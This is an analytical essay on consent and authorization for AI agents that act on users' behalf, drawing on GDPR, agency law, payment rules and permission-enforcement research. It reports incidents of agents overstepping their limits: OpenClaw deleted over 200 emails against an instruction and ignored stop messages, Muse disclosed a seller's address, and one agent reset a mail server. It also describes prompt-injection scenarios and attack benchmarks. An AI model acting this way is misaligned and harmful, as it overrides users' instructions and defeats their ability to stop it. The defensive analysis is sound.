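| Permitted recipients | The rail company and one friend | Mostly, though other companies may operate parts of the rail company's site | Yes, for websites and email addresses |
| Data sources | Thursday's calendar and mail from the rail company | Yes | Yes, if it filters by date and sender before the model reads anything |
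| Unprompted work | Nothing after this booking | Yes | Yes, by blocking scheduled tasks and other triggers |
| Asking before a named event | Before paying | Yes | Yes, if the payment goes through a service that can hold it |
| Asking before "important" actions | Before anything important | No, because people disagree about what is important | Not reliably, because a model has to judge |
| Content of messages | Nothing about health | Yes | Only partly, because a model has to interpret the text |
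| Number of steps | At most 50 | No, because few travelers know how many steps a booking takes | Yes, by counting |

Limits based on amounts, times and names work best because software can check them without understanding the errand. It can detect, for example, that €64 is more than €60. A step limit is just as easy to enforce, and the AEPD lists "hard step limits" among its measures for controlling agents. But a traveler can't make a meaningful choice between 50 steps and 200, so the provider should set this limit.

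Enforcing a limit requires software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. Yan's program can do this. If several of the user's rules apply to a tool, the program applies the strictest one, and if no rule applies or the classification fails, the user gets a prompt. However, the program classifies a tool by its general description, not the details of each request, so it would treat a payment of €6 like one of €600. A spending cap needs software that reads the amount. Yan also mentions Conleash, a research system that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and the details of the request. With limits on payee and amount, approving a payment to the rail company would not authorize one to a taxi firm.

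When Yan's checkpoint referred uncertain classifications to the user, the share of tools that got past a "never" rule fell only from 14% to 11%, because the model assigned high confidence to most of its errors. Unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

Enforcement is even harder in a logged-in browser, where a purchase can look like any other click. Software can easily block a whole website, but to block a single action on a permitted site, it has to determine what each button does.

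Even perfectly enforced bounds would only limit how much can go wrong, without determining how well the agent acts within them. A message to the friend that mentions the hospital appointment discloses something about the user's health, yet it goes to a permitted recipient, costs nothing and arrives before six, so it stays within every bound that software can easily enforce. The agent could also stay within its bounds and buy a €59 ticket for the wrong Thursday.

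Consent may be specific and informed if the company tells the user which data the agent can open, who can receive it, and that a model will choose the words. A user who knows these things understands the main risk. The company can't foresee each decision the model will make, but it can say which decisions it has left to the model.

Users would still have to choose sensible bounds. If the cheapest fare is €64, an agent with a €60 cap has to come back with a question, which the user can easily answer. A user who sets the cap at €500 to avoid such questions gives equally specific consent but gets much less protection from it.

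### Two users who expected to be asked

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw help with her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Yue then connected her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, and later posted screenshots of them. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working.

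Yue's real inbox was larger than the test inbox. Barrientos, in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, attributes the deletions to context compaction, the condensing of a long history, which removed Yue's instruction. Compaction can also make Claude Code's classifier lose a limit the user typed. Dataconomy likewise reports that the high-volume inbox triggered the loss of Yue's safety constraints. These accounts rely largely on Yue's own posts.

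Yue had clearly told the agent when it must ask, but only in a typed instruction. Yan cites the case and notes that such an instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read the mailbox but not to change it, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

Yue first tested her agent on an unimportant inbox, which is a sensible way to become informed. She then made the same kind of request in a larger inbox, and the difference in size was enough to change what the agent did. A user who has watched an agent handle one train booking well knows less than they may think about how it will manage a month of business travel.

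Yue's attempt to stop the agent also relied on messages that it could ignore. Jenkins and colleagues argue that human oversight requires knowledge of the situation, the authority to act and the power to intervene. Yue knew what was happening and had the authority to stop the agent, but she couldn't do so from her phone.

Matt Robb, whose keyboard buyer arrived at his building in Toronto, had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location, according to EconoTimes. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so that Muse could reply without a new prompt. He expected another prompt before Muse accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he later reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing his address.

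*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., according to Muse's message to Robb. Muse told the buyer at 9:27 that Robb was there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. David Singleton, who works on Muse, initially said Meta had consistently found in similar cases that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had already shown up.

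Both statements may be accurate. Robb had given Muse standing permission to send replies, so it needed no further approval to send these. EconoTimes reports that Meta, after its review, said it had found "no breach of privacy controls". If so, the software applied the setting correctly, and Robb had misunderstood what it allowed. He says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

A separate choice for each purpose would not have helped Robb, because answering questions about the keyboard, giving out the address and agreeing to a pickup all served the sale. He needed the prompt to separate these actions by their consequences. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. Arntz also advises users to check who can receive what the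 agent writes, since "anyone who messages me" is a much larger group than people the user has approved.

Software could enforce part of what Robb wanted by holding any outgoing message that contained his stored address. Agreements to meet would be harder to detect, because a message like "see you at eight" contains no address. After the incident, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. Unless Muse turns that instruction into a rule that software enforces, he is relying on the same kind of limit that failed Yue.

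### When acceptable choices add up to an unacceptable risk

The trouble came from combining Robb's two choices, neither of which was reckless. A stored pickup address does little harm while the seller answers the messages, and automatic replies do little harm if the agent has no private information to reveal.

Meta had already published advice about dangerous combinations, the Agents Rule of Two. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection attacks reliably, Meta tells developers that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

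- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

According to MEXC's summary of the rule, if a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

McKerchar notes that the agent follows an attacker's planted instructions with the user's privileges, and that the user never sees the attack. Such an attack is harder if the agent lacks any one of three abilities. If it can't read text from strangers, the attacker has no obvious way in. If it can't access private data, there is less to steal, and if it can't communicate externally, it can't send the data away.

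Suppose the user in the train example sets up the agent over a week. On Monday they let it read their mail. This gives the agent two of the three properties, because a mailbox contains private messages and anyone who knows the address can add to it. On Tuesday they let it send mail, but only with their approval. The agent now has all three. On Friday, tired of the prompts, they choose "always allow". From then on, a stranger could send an email instructing the agent to find a password reset code and forward it, and nobody would see the agent's message before it went out.

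Each choice could pass the tests for consent, since the company could have asked for each one separately, in plain language, and made refusal easy. All three choices also serve the same purpose, handling correspondence. But no request described the combined risk, because no single choice created it. On Friday the user changed a behavior setting without giving the agent any new permission, and this removed the supervision that had made the other two choices reasonably safe.

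Splitting permissions more finely doesn't solve this, and it can make the result harder to explain. Three independent switches allow eight combinations, and ten allow 1,024. A company can't describe a thousand combinations to its users the way it can describe a few packages, but its software can check each combination against a simple rule and respond when the user is about to add the third property.

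Separate choices still work well for uses of data that the agent doesn't need to do its job. A user can refuse to let the provider choose advertisements based on their mail without making the agent more dangerous. Separate choices are harder to make when powers interact, as with reading strangers' messages and sending replies, because the risk of allowing one depends on what else the user has already allowed.

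Because Meta's rule applies to each session, a provider could sometimes split a task between sessions instead of prompting the user to supervise it. One session could search the mail for the railcard number without being able to send or buy anything. A second could receive the number and buy the ticket without access to the mailbox. The software between them would have to check that it was passing on only a number in the expected format, since free text could carry an attacker's instruction.

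Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". But some pairs are still risky. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can place orders might buy the wrong thing because of a planted instruction, even if it never sees private data. The rule also doesn't distinguish between a shopping list and a doctor's letter if both count as private.

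The danger can also arise without an attacker. Nobody appears to have attacked Yue's agent or Robb's, but both agents read messages from other people, had access to private information and could act on it. Robb told Sataua that Muse gave out his address "when the guy asked". Under Meta's rule, both agents should have worked under supervision. Yue asked for supervision in an instruction that the software didn't enforce, and Robb gave up supervision of his replies when he chose "Allow Always".

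Other parts of the GDPR require companies to consider the whole system. They must keep personal data secure and, if the processing is likely to create a high risk, assess its impact before they begin. These duties apply whatever the user has agreed to. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat. The provider knows how its settings interact, so it can notice much more easily than the user when a new permission makes earlier ones dangerous.

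## Do other rules of authorization fit agents better than consent?

Someone who sends a human assistant to buy a train ticket doesn't list every step either. Agency law has long governed such errands. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. US courts widely rely on the summary of these rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

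### Authority to do what the task requires

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an assistant has actual authority to do something if, when they do it, they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but has no authority to sell a house.

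By this test, a human assistant booking the train could look up the railcard number, choose between two similar departures and pay the fare without asking again. They could not use the mail to select advertisements. They might be able to order a taxi to the station, depending on what they knew about the user. The rule can cover tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, because whether each act is authorized depends on what the instruction and the circumstances justify at the time.

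Authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Under section 3.09, it ends once the assistant should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. For example, an assistant who reads an email canceling Thursday's trip should not buy the ticket without checking. The GDPR has no such rule for consent.

Two US cases suggest when an assistant may accept a seller's conditions. In Dye v. Tamko, roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping, and a federal appeals court held in 2018 that the terms bound the homeowners who had hired them. According to the American Law Institute (2018), the court cited a Restatement comment that someone who wants a thing done normally also wants the usual steps taken. In Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission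 form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. By analogy, an assistant could probably accept the rail company's standard conditions, but not sign away the user's right to sue over something else.

Agency law is stricter about conflicts of interest. Suppose an AI agent finds the same item at $425 and $450 and chooses the $450 offer because its maker has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar point about an AI agent that collects training data for its maker while working for a user.

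Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Agency law therefore requires specific consent to the agent's conflicts of interest, but not to each step of the task. Under this rule, an AI agent would ask the user few questions about how to book a train, but would ask clearly about any commission its maker earns on the ticket.

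However, agency law assumes that an agent is a person who can owe these duties. According to a textbook by Kleinberger (2011), a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, though some scholars dispute it. The usual European view, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?*, is that an AI agent is a technical means of expressing the user's will.

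This matters because liability gives human agents much of their reason to be careful. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a person authorized to spend $100 on overnight delivery spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 themselves. Software has no money to lose, and Cheong, Hua and colleagues add in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it has no reputation or freedom to protect either. They also doubt that its judgment is dependable enough for a test of reasonable belief, and cite an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

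An AI agent also answers to more than one party. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that build AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep influencing what the software does while it supposedly acts for the user. Requiring complete loyalty to the user would not solve this. Cheong and colleagues note that an agent could be dangerous if it ignored its maker's safety limits to please a user.

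### Approval of one amount and one payee

European payment law usually requires a person to approve each online payment, and it makes that approval narrow. Under strong customer authentication, the bank or other payment provider checks at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

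In the train booking, the user might use their phone to approve a €48 payment to the rail company. If the AI agent then added a €6 seat reservation, the code would no longer be valid. A taxi would need its own approval. Unlike Apple's password prompt, one approval therefore could not allow further spending for a period of time, and the payment provider would enforce this limit whatever the model did.

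The regulation also lets providers skip the check in some cases. These exemptions resemble standing rules, except that the law sets their conditions.

| Exemption | Main conditions | What an AI agent might do without a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to €30 each; since the last check, earlier payments total at most €100 or number at most five in a row | Buy a €28 ticket |
| Trusted payees | The payer has put the payee on a list, which requires a check | Pay the rail company again, with no fixed cap on the amount |
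| Recurring payments | Same amount and same payee; the first payment requires a check | Renew a monthly pass at the same price |
| Low-risk payments | The fraud rate and amount stay within set thresholds, and the provider detects nothing abnormal | Buy a ticket that fits the user's usual spending |

The exemptions fit agents less well than the basic rule because they guard mainly against fraud. If the rail company is a trusted payee, an agent that misunderstands its instructions could buy an expensive ticket without the user seeing the price. The provider's fraud monitoring might flag unusual spending, but an agent's mistakes may not follow the same pattern as theft.

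The regulation limits viewing account information as well as making payments. People need a strong check the first time they view their balance and last 90 days of payments, and again after 180 days, but not each time in between. The same interval applies if they use an authorized account information service. Most agents' access to mail has no comparable expiry, so a user who connected a mailbox for one trip may forget that it is still connected.

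Approving an amount and a payee doesn't specify what the money buys. The user could approve €48 to the right company for a ticket on the wrong Thursday. In the United States, people can cancel some purchases made by software if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. That may help with the ticket, but only after the purchase.

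Osborne Clarke notes that European law has no separate regime for payments by AI agents. It is still unclear how these payments satisfy the rules on authorization and who is liable. A new Payment Services Regulation will govern strong authentication directly in every member state, according to PwC Legal (2026). Current payment systems are also designed for a human to be present at checkout and offer little support for delegation, says Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

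### Signed mandates for purchases

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to fill this gap, and FIDO working groups are to continue standardizing it, according to the AP2 project. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of signed digital document. A Checkout Mandate proves to the seller that the AI agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

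If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If they are not, the process has three steps:

1. The user approves "open" mandates, which set constraints on the purchase.
2. The AI agent finds something to buy, fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates with its own digital key.
3. The seller and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the constraints.

Ordinary program code, not a language model, has to perform these checks. The screen where the user approves a mandate must also work without a language model, because AP2 treats the AI agent itself as a potential attacker.

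The user could approve one train ticket from the rail company for this Thursday, costing up to €60, with a mandate that expires at 6 p.m. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still leaves time for the task. If the seller's software has a constraint for travel dates, it could then reject a ticket for next Thursday. A check of only the amount and payee would not detect the wrong date. AP2 lets developers add new types of constraint if they specify how to evaluate them.

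If the user disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts also serve as evidence of which limits the user approved and what the AI agent bought. Neither fact can be established from a record that somebody turned on an agent mode.

The weakest point is the drafting of the mandate, which the AI agent does before the user approves anything. The specification does not cover how the AI agent turns "Book me a train for Thursday" into a list of constraints. If it writes €600 instead of €60 and the user approves without reading, the later checks will enforce the wrong limit. The current version also does not cover passing a mandate to another AI agent. Because mandates cover purchases, they do not limit what the AI agent reads in the mailbox or writes to the friend.

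### Consent to an area of research

Biobanks face a consent problem more like giving an agent access to a mailbox than giving it a payment card, because they collect samples and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. UK Biobank, for example, asked its roughly 500,000 participants to agree to health-related research in general, which is called broad consent.

Recital 33 of the GDPR allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. The research must follow recognized ethical standards, and in practice an independent ethics committee usually reviews it. The participant agrees to something less specific, and in return somebody other than the researcher examines what happens to the data.

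The EDPB reads the recital narrowly. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, it says that consent must still be specific, and that researchers who can describe their purpose only in general terms must compensate. They might ask for further consent as the project advances, keep participants informed, or make a research plan available. The EDPB is stricter still when the research uses health data or other special categories of data.

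Dynamic consent builds in this continuing contact. Kaye and colleagues described it in a 2015 article as an online interface through which participants follow how researchers use their data and change their choices over time. Participants can also decide how researchers contact them, and those who dislike repeated questions can give broad consent instead. That option is much like a behavior setting, since it determines how often the person has to decide.

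An agent's provider could borrow both ideas. The user would agree to "travel" as an area, and the provider would tell them when the agent started doing something new in that area, such as booking hotels. Before that, an outside committee would examine the product, including whether "travel" was narrow enough and whether the settings worked as described. The committee might catch faults that few users would find on their own, such as the one Michael and Roesner found in Claude's "Needs approval" setting.

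Recital 33 does not extend to AI assistants, and the reasons for it are weaker here. Medical research produces knowledge that may benefit everyone, while a company that sells an assistant has a commercial reason to define the areas of consent broadly. Ethics committees can review a study because researchers follow a protocol, but an agent chooses its steps within minutes. A biobank rarely acts on a participant's behalf, whereas an agent can spend a user's money before any update reaches them. An agent used every day could also produce far more updates than a biobank, so dynamic consent might bring back the fatigue that broad consent avoids.

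### Duties that apply whatever the user clicks

Some scholars would rely less on consent. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that US law increasingly relies on consent, even as doubts about whether it works have grown. Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent in privacy law is a fiction. He says that people cannot learn enough to judge the risks, and that asking them about everything, as he thinks the GDPR does, overwhelms them. He also argues that clearer consent can make matters worse, because a company with a documented "yes" may feel entitled to do more with the data.

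Solove does not want to abolish consent. He wants the law to treat it as "murky", so that it gives companies only a weak and limited license to use data. That license would depend on four duties, which could apply to the train booking as follows:

- **Obtain consent appropriately.** Greater risks require a more demanding request. A simple notice might do for reading Thursday's calendar, but unlimited spending would need a warning that slows the user down.
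- **Respect reasonable expectations.** A sentence in the terms would not let the provider train its models on the user's mail, because people who book a train do not expect that.
- **Be loyal.** The provider would have to put the user's interest in a cheap ticket before its own interest in a commission.
- **Avoid unreasonable risk.** Consent would be invalid if the danger was out of proportion to the benefit, as it might be when an agent reads strangers' emails and sends private data without supervision.

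These duties bind the company, so they avoid agency law's problem that software cannot owe duties. Data protection by default is already similar, though it concerns the amount of data, not the provider's loyalty. The duties might have helped Matt Robb. Meta found no breach of privacy controls, but under Solove's approach it would also have to consider whether someone who allows automatic replies reasonably expects the software to arrange a visit to their home.

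Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is a way to decide what people may reasonably expect. Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set it out in a 2004 article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the context the information comes from. A description of a flow must include the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or in exchange for something.

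The railcard number can go from the user to the rail company, because the company needs it to apply the discount. A hospital appointment that the clinic shared in confidence should not reach the rail company. The user may choose to tell the friend about the appointment, but the agent should not make that choice. The theory also protects the friend, because the user's consent cannot change the norms that apply to the friend's messages. The theory is more precise than purpose here, since all these disclosures could be part of arranging the same trip.

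The weakness of contextual integrity is that norms take time to form, and people have little experience of software that reads and answers their mail. Nissenbaum proposes comparing a new practice with the existing one and asking whether it better serves the values and aims of the context. That is a sensible method for a regulator, but software cannot easily apply it to each message, because a model would have to interpret the content and the relationship, with the same risk of error as an automated reviewer.

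### The objection that duties override what people want

Duties like these can prevent people from doing what they want with their own data. A person who finds screens hard to use may gladly let an agent read all their mail, pay every bill and write to their relatives without asking. A regulator might consider this an unreasonable risk, but the person's alternative may be depending on a neighbor.

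Solove acknowledges the objection, noting that some people want to trade their data for discounts and that a law overriding every flawed choice would leave people little choice. He would forbid unreasonable risks, but not risks that are merely high. People may buy unhealthy food, for instance, but the law does not let them consent to tainted food. This rule would probably protect the choice of the person who depends on the agent, because the benefit to them is large. It would not justify the provider selling what it learned from their mail.

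The harder problem is that someone has to decide what is reasonable, often after the harm has occurred. Solove regards this uncertainty as an advantage because it makes companies cautious. But a cautious provider might withdraw useful features or add prompts to protect itself. Software also needs definite limits, and an engineer can't tell from a duty to be reasonable whether the default spending cap should be €60 or €200.

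*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) argues that the law should instead respond to the failures of consent by requiring evidence that people actually understood what they agreed to. It argues that this is affordable because companies already test comprehension in online training courses. Before Robb could select "Allow Always", Muse might have asked him whether that setting would let it send his address to a buyer. A wrong answer would have revealed the misunderstanding before any harm. Such a test respects people's choices better than a ban does, but few users would tolerate a test for every permission, so it suits rare and risky changes.

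It would also slow people down, which Guggenberger (2025) sees as useful in itself in *Consent as Friction*. He argues that strict consent rules can make harmful business models too expensive to run, even though they may do little to give people control. He thinks the GDPR's requirements could do this to personalized advertising, because they make consent hard to obtain, easy to withdraw and limited to its original purpose.

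Guggenberger draws his evidence from laws in Illinois and Texas that require companies to get informed consent before collecting biometric data, such as face scans. A company that puts facial recognition in a doorbell would need consent from strangers who walk past. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a Texas lawsuit over a feature that suggested whom to tag in photos. Guggenberger reports that several large technology companies have held back facial recognition products because of such rules.

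The friend in the train booking is in much the same position as the stranger at the door. If a provider needed the consent of everyone whose messages it wanted to keep for its own purposes, it would probably stop keeping them. That would be a loss to the provider, but the user could still get a ticket.

Friction works badly when it interrupts the task the user requested, because it causes approval fatigue. Guggenberger's argument therefore supports requiring consent for uses that mainly benefit the provider, such as advertising, but gives little reason to add prompts to steps the user has asked for.

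## What would a consent flow that meets the standard look like?

If a consent flow should add friction mainly for uses that benefit the provider, the provider should ask users few questions about the task they requested and clear questions about everything else. The number of questions depends on how finely the provider divides the agent's capabilities.

### Sixty choices or four rules

Suppose the agent could use five kinds of data (mail, calendar, files, logged-in websites and a payment card), take four kinds of action (read, change, send and spend) and deal with three recipients (the rail company, the friend and the provider itself). A separate choice for every combination would mean 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 choices. At ten seconds each, they would take ten minutes, which is longer than the booking itself. Some combinations make no sense, such as using a calendar to spend money, but each new recipient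 would add another 20. The AEPD's categories of data, processing and recipient multiply in the same way.

Yan's participants wrote only four rules, on spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. Yan kept the number of rules small by reducing a finer scheme to these four categories. The finer scheme recorded what a tool does, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own accounts.

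That grouping misses important distinctions in the train booking. A rule about sending treats the friend and a stranger alike, and a rule about spending treats €48 and €480 alike. "Private information" includes both Thursday's meeting and the letter from the clinic. The grouping also ignores purpose, so one answer would cover searching the mail for a railcard number and searching it to choose advertisements. Broad rules can also block useful actions. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions but also 11 that the task required.

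A consent flow can get the missing detail from the user's task. Once the user has typed "Book me a train for Thursday and let my friend know", most of the sixty combinations are irrelevant, and software can propose limits for the rest. The four rules can still apply to anything the task does not cover.

### The flow for one train ticket

The assistant starts without access to the user's accounts. After the user types the request, it shows one screen with these limits:

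- Read Thursday's calendar.
- Read mail from the rail company to find a railcard number.
- Buy one ticket for Thursday from the rail company, for up to €60.
- Send one message to a friend, whom the user picks from their contacts.
- End all access at 6 p.m. today.

The user can change or switch off any line and approve the rest with one button, because everything on the list serves the same purpose. The rail company's mail could still reveal health data, for example if the user once booked wheelchair assistance, so the screen also includes a request for explicit consent to use that data. Later, the user approves the payment and the message separately, making four decisions in all.

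The table gives the basis for each step. "Law" refers to EU law. Limits by default and payment approval apply regardless of the provider's legal ground, while the other legal requirements apply if the provider relies on consent. "Regulator" means a regulator's non-binding recommendation. "Inference" means the step follows from the experiments and incidents, though no rule requires it.

| Step | In the train booking | Basis |
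|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit access to the task | The assistant asks only for what this trip needs | Law for the limits; inference for waiting until the user has described the task |
| 2. Separate the provider's own purposes | Model training and advertising each have their own switch, which starts off | Law |
| 3. Separate each behavior change | "Pay without asking me" is a different choice from "message my friend without asking me" | Inference |
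| 4. Keep the rest working after a refusal | Without access to mail, the user can type in the railcard number | Law for data the booking does not need; inference for the rest |
| 5. Set caps and an expiry time | One ticket, €60, 6 p.m. | Regulator for stating limits; inference for enforcing them in software |
| 6. Save prompts for actions that are hard to undo or reach other people | The payment and the message | Law for most online payments; regulator for the message |
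| 7. Check for dangerous combinations | The software objects if the user removes the last safeguard | Regulator |
| 8. Provide a log, a stop button and revocation | All three are on the screen that shows the task's progress | Law for easy withdrawal; regulator for the log and the stop button |
| 9. Keep proof | The provider stores what the user saw and chose | Law |
| 10. Ask again after important changes | A new recipient or a higher cap needs a new answer | Law if the processing changes considerably; inference for smaller changes |

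Agents often get more access than a task requires because the available credentials are too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an access token for code repositories that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A developer who wants help with one repository gives the agent access to all of them. Withholding a credential is safer than telling the agent not to use it because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity.

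A user who refuses one line should lose only the help that depended on it. Someone who withholds their calendar can type in a departure time, and if they withhold their card, the agent can leave the ticket in the basket for them to buy. But the provider may not make the agent mode conditional on consent to model training. Mondaq's *EDPB's Updated Guidelines on Consent under GDPR* quotes a passage on cookie walls in which the EDPB applies its rule against such conditions to "services and functionalities". An agent mode is a functionality, so a provider could hardly defend the condition by saying that people who refuse can still use the ordinary chatbot.

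A change in the assistant's behavior needs its own explanation of the consequences. Matt Robb knew that "Allow Always" covered replies, but not that a reply could contain his address. Yan suggests showing examples of the actions a rule would cover and estimating how often the assistant would still ask for approval. If the user has approved several messages to the same friend, the assistant could offer a rule for that friend alone and keep asking about everyone else.

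For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This might suit moving a calendar entry within the limits the user has approved. It would not work as consent to a new use of data, because silence does not count as consent under the GDPR.

The two prompts in the booking appear once the details are known. The first shows the train, date, price and seller, and the second shows the recipient and the exact words of the message. The user can then catch a ticket for the wrong Thursday or a message that mentions the hospital appointment.

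These prompts also provide the supervision that the rule of two requires, since the agent reads outside content, sees private data, and can pay and send messages. If the user tries to switch off the message prompt while the agent can read incoming mail, the software should refuse, in line with the AEPD's guide, or offer to remove one of the other powers. Noyan's design for companies, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, also prohibits certain combinations of powers and sets limits based on the employee's role and current task.

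An expiry time removes access that was justified when the agent used it but isn't anymore. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each action correctly from limiting access over its whole lifetime, and an agent can have every action correctly authorized without its access being properly limited over time. The user has to be able to press the stop button from any of their devices, and it has to cut off the agent's access immediately. Summer Yue could only send messages to her agent, which ignored them.

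To prove consent, the provider should keep the wording of the screen, what the user chose and when, and the limits as the software enforced them. It should also record when each prompt appeared and how the user answered. With Claude's "Needs approval" setting, this record would have shown that some of the promised prompts never appeared. The provider does not need to copy the user's mail into the record.

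The limits the user approved determine which changes are important enough to require new consent. A new recipient always requires it. A new tool does if it brings in another kind of data or another company that relies on the user's consent. A model update does not if the new model works within the same limits, unless the agent will ask less often. This matters mostly for rules that outlast the task, since few updates will arrive during an afternoon's booking. The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents find their tools, already recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

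### Enforcing the limits outside the model

A language model can misread or lose a limit that exists only in its instructions. Three research systems avoid this by placing a checkpoint between the agent and the user's accounts.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of rules about tools and the details of each call. For the train, one rule might allow a mail search only if the sender is the rail company, and another a purchase only if the price is €60 or less. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule allows.

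The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Once the agent has chosen a train, for example, the model might narrow the purchase rule to that train. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, they require approval. Otherwise, they take effect automatically. If a planted instruction in an email leads the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, the solver will classify that as an expansion regardless of how the model justifies it.

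Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent did its tasks about as well as before. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

The 1.0% comes from a test that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Approving everything removes Progent's guarantee, so this result depended on the rule-writing model rarely proposing what the attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Ordinary users would probably be less careful than that reviewer, since Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw under their own "ask" rules. Progent also cannot prevent a bad choice within the rules, such as an inconvenient train, and does not yet cover agents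 that click on a screen.

AC4A, a system that Sharma and Grossman (2026) built for both connected apps and browsers, attaches permissions to data instead of tools. For example, it represents a calendar as a tree of years, months and days. Each permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the app works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A blocks the call unless the user's permissions cover all of them. On a web page, AC4A hides the parts the agent may not use before the agent sees them.

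Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a flight booking that used Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user gave permission for that flight, and it needed separate permission to read the credit card. The demonstration shows that the checks can work on real websites, but it does not show how well they resist attackers or whether ordinary users could manage them.

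AC4A also shows how revocation can mislead people. If a user has allowed access to October and separately to the whole year, the agent can still access October after the user removes the October permission. A "revoke" button should therefore show what the agent can still reach. Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them and cannot yet include a spending cap.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of permissions that would let the agent carry out its plan, using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already offer. Several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar's interface, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way. MiniScope weights each scope by how many operations it allows, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every step of the plan. The user can allow that set once, for the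 session or always, or refuse it. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call and adds the credentials only if the call is within the granted permissions.

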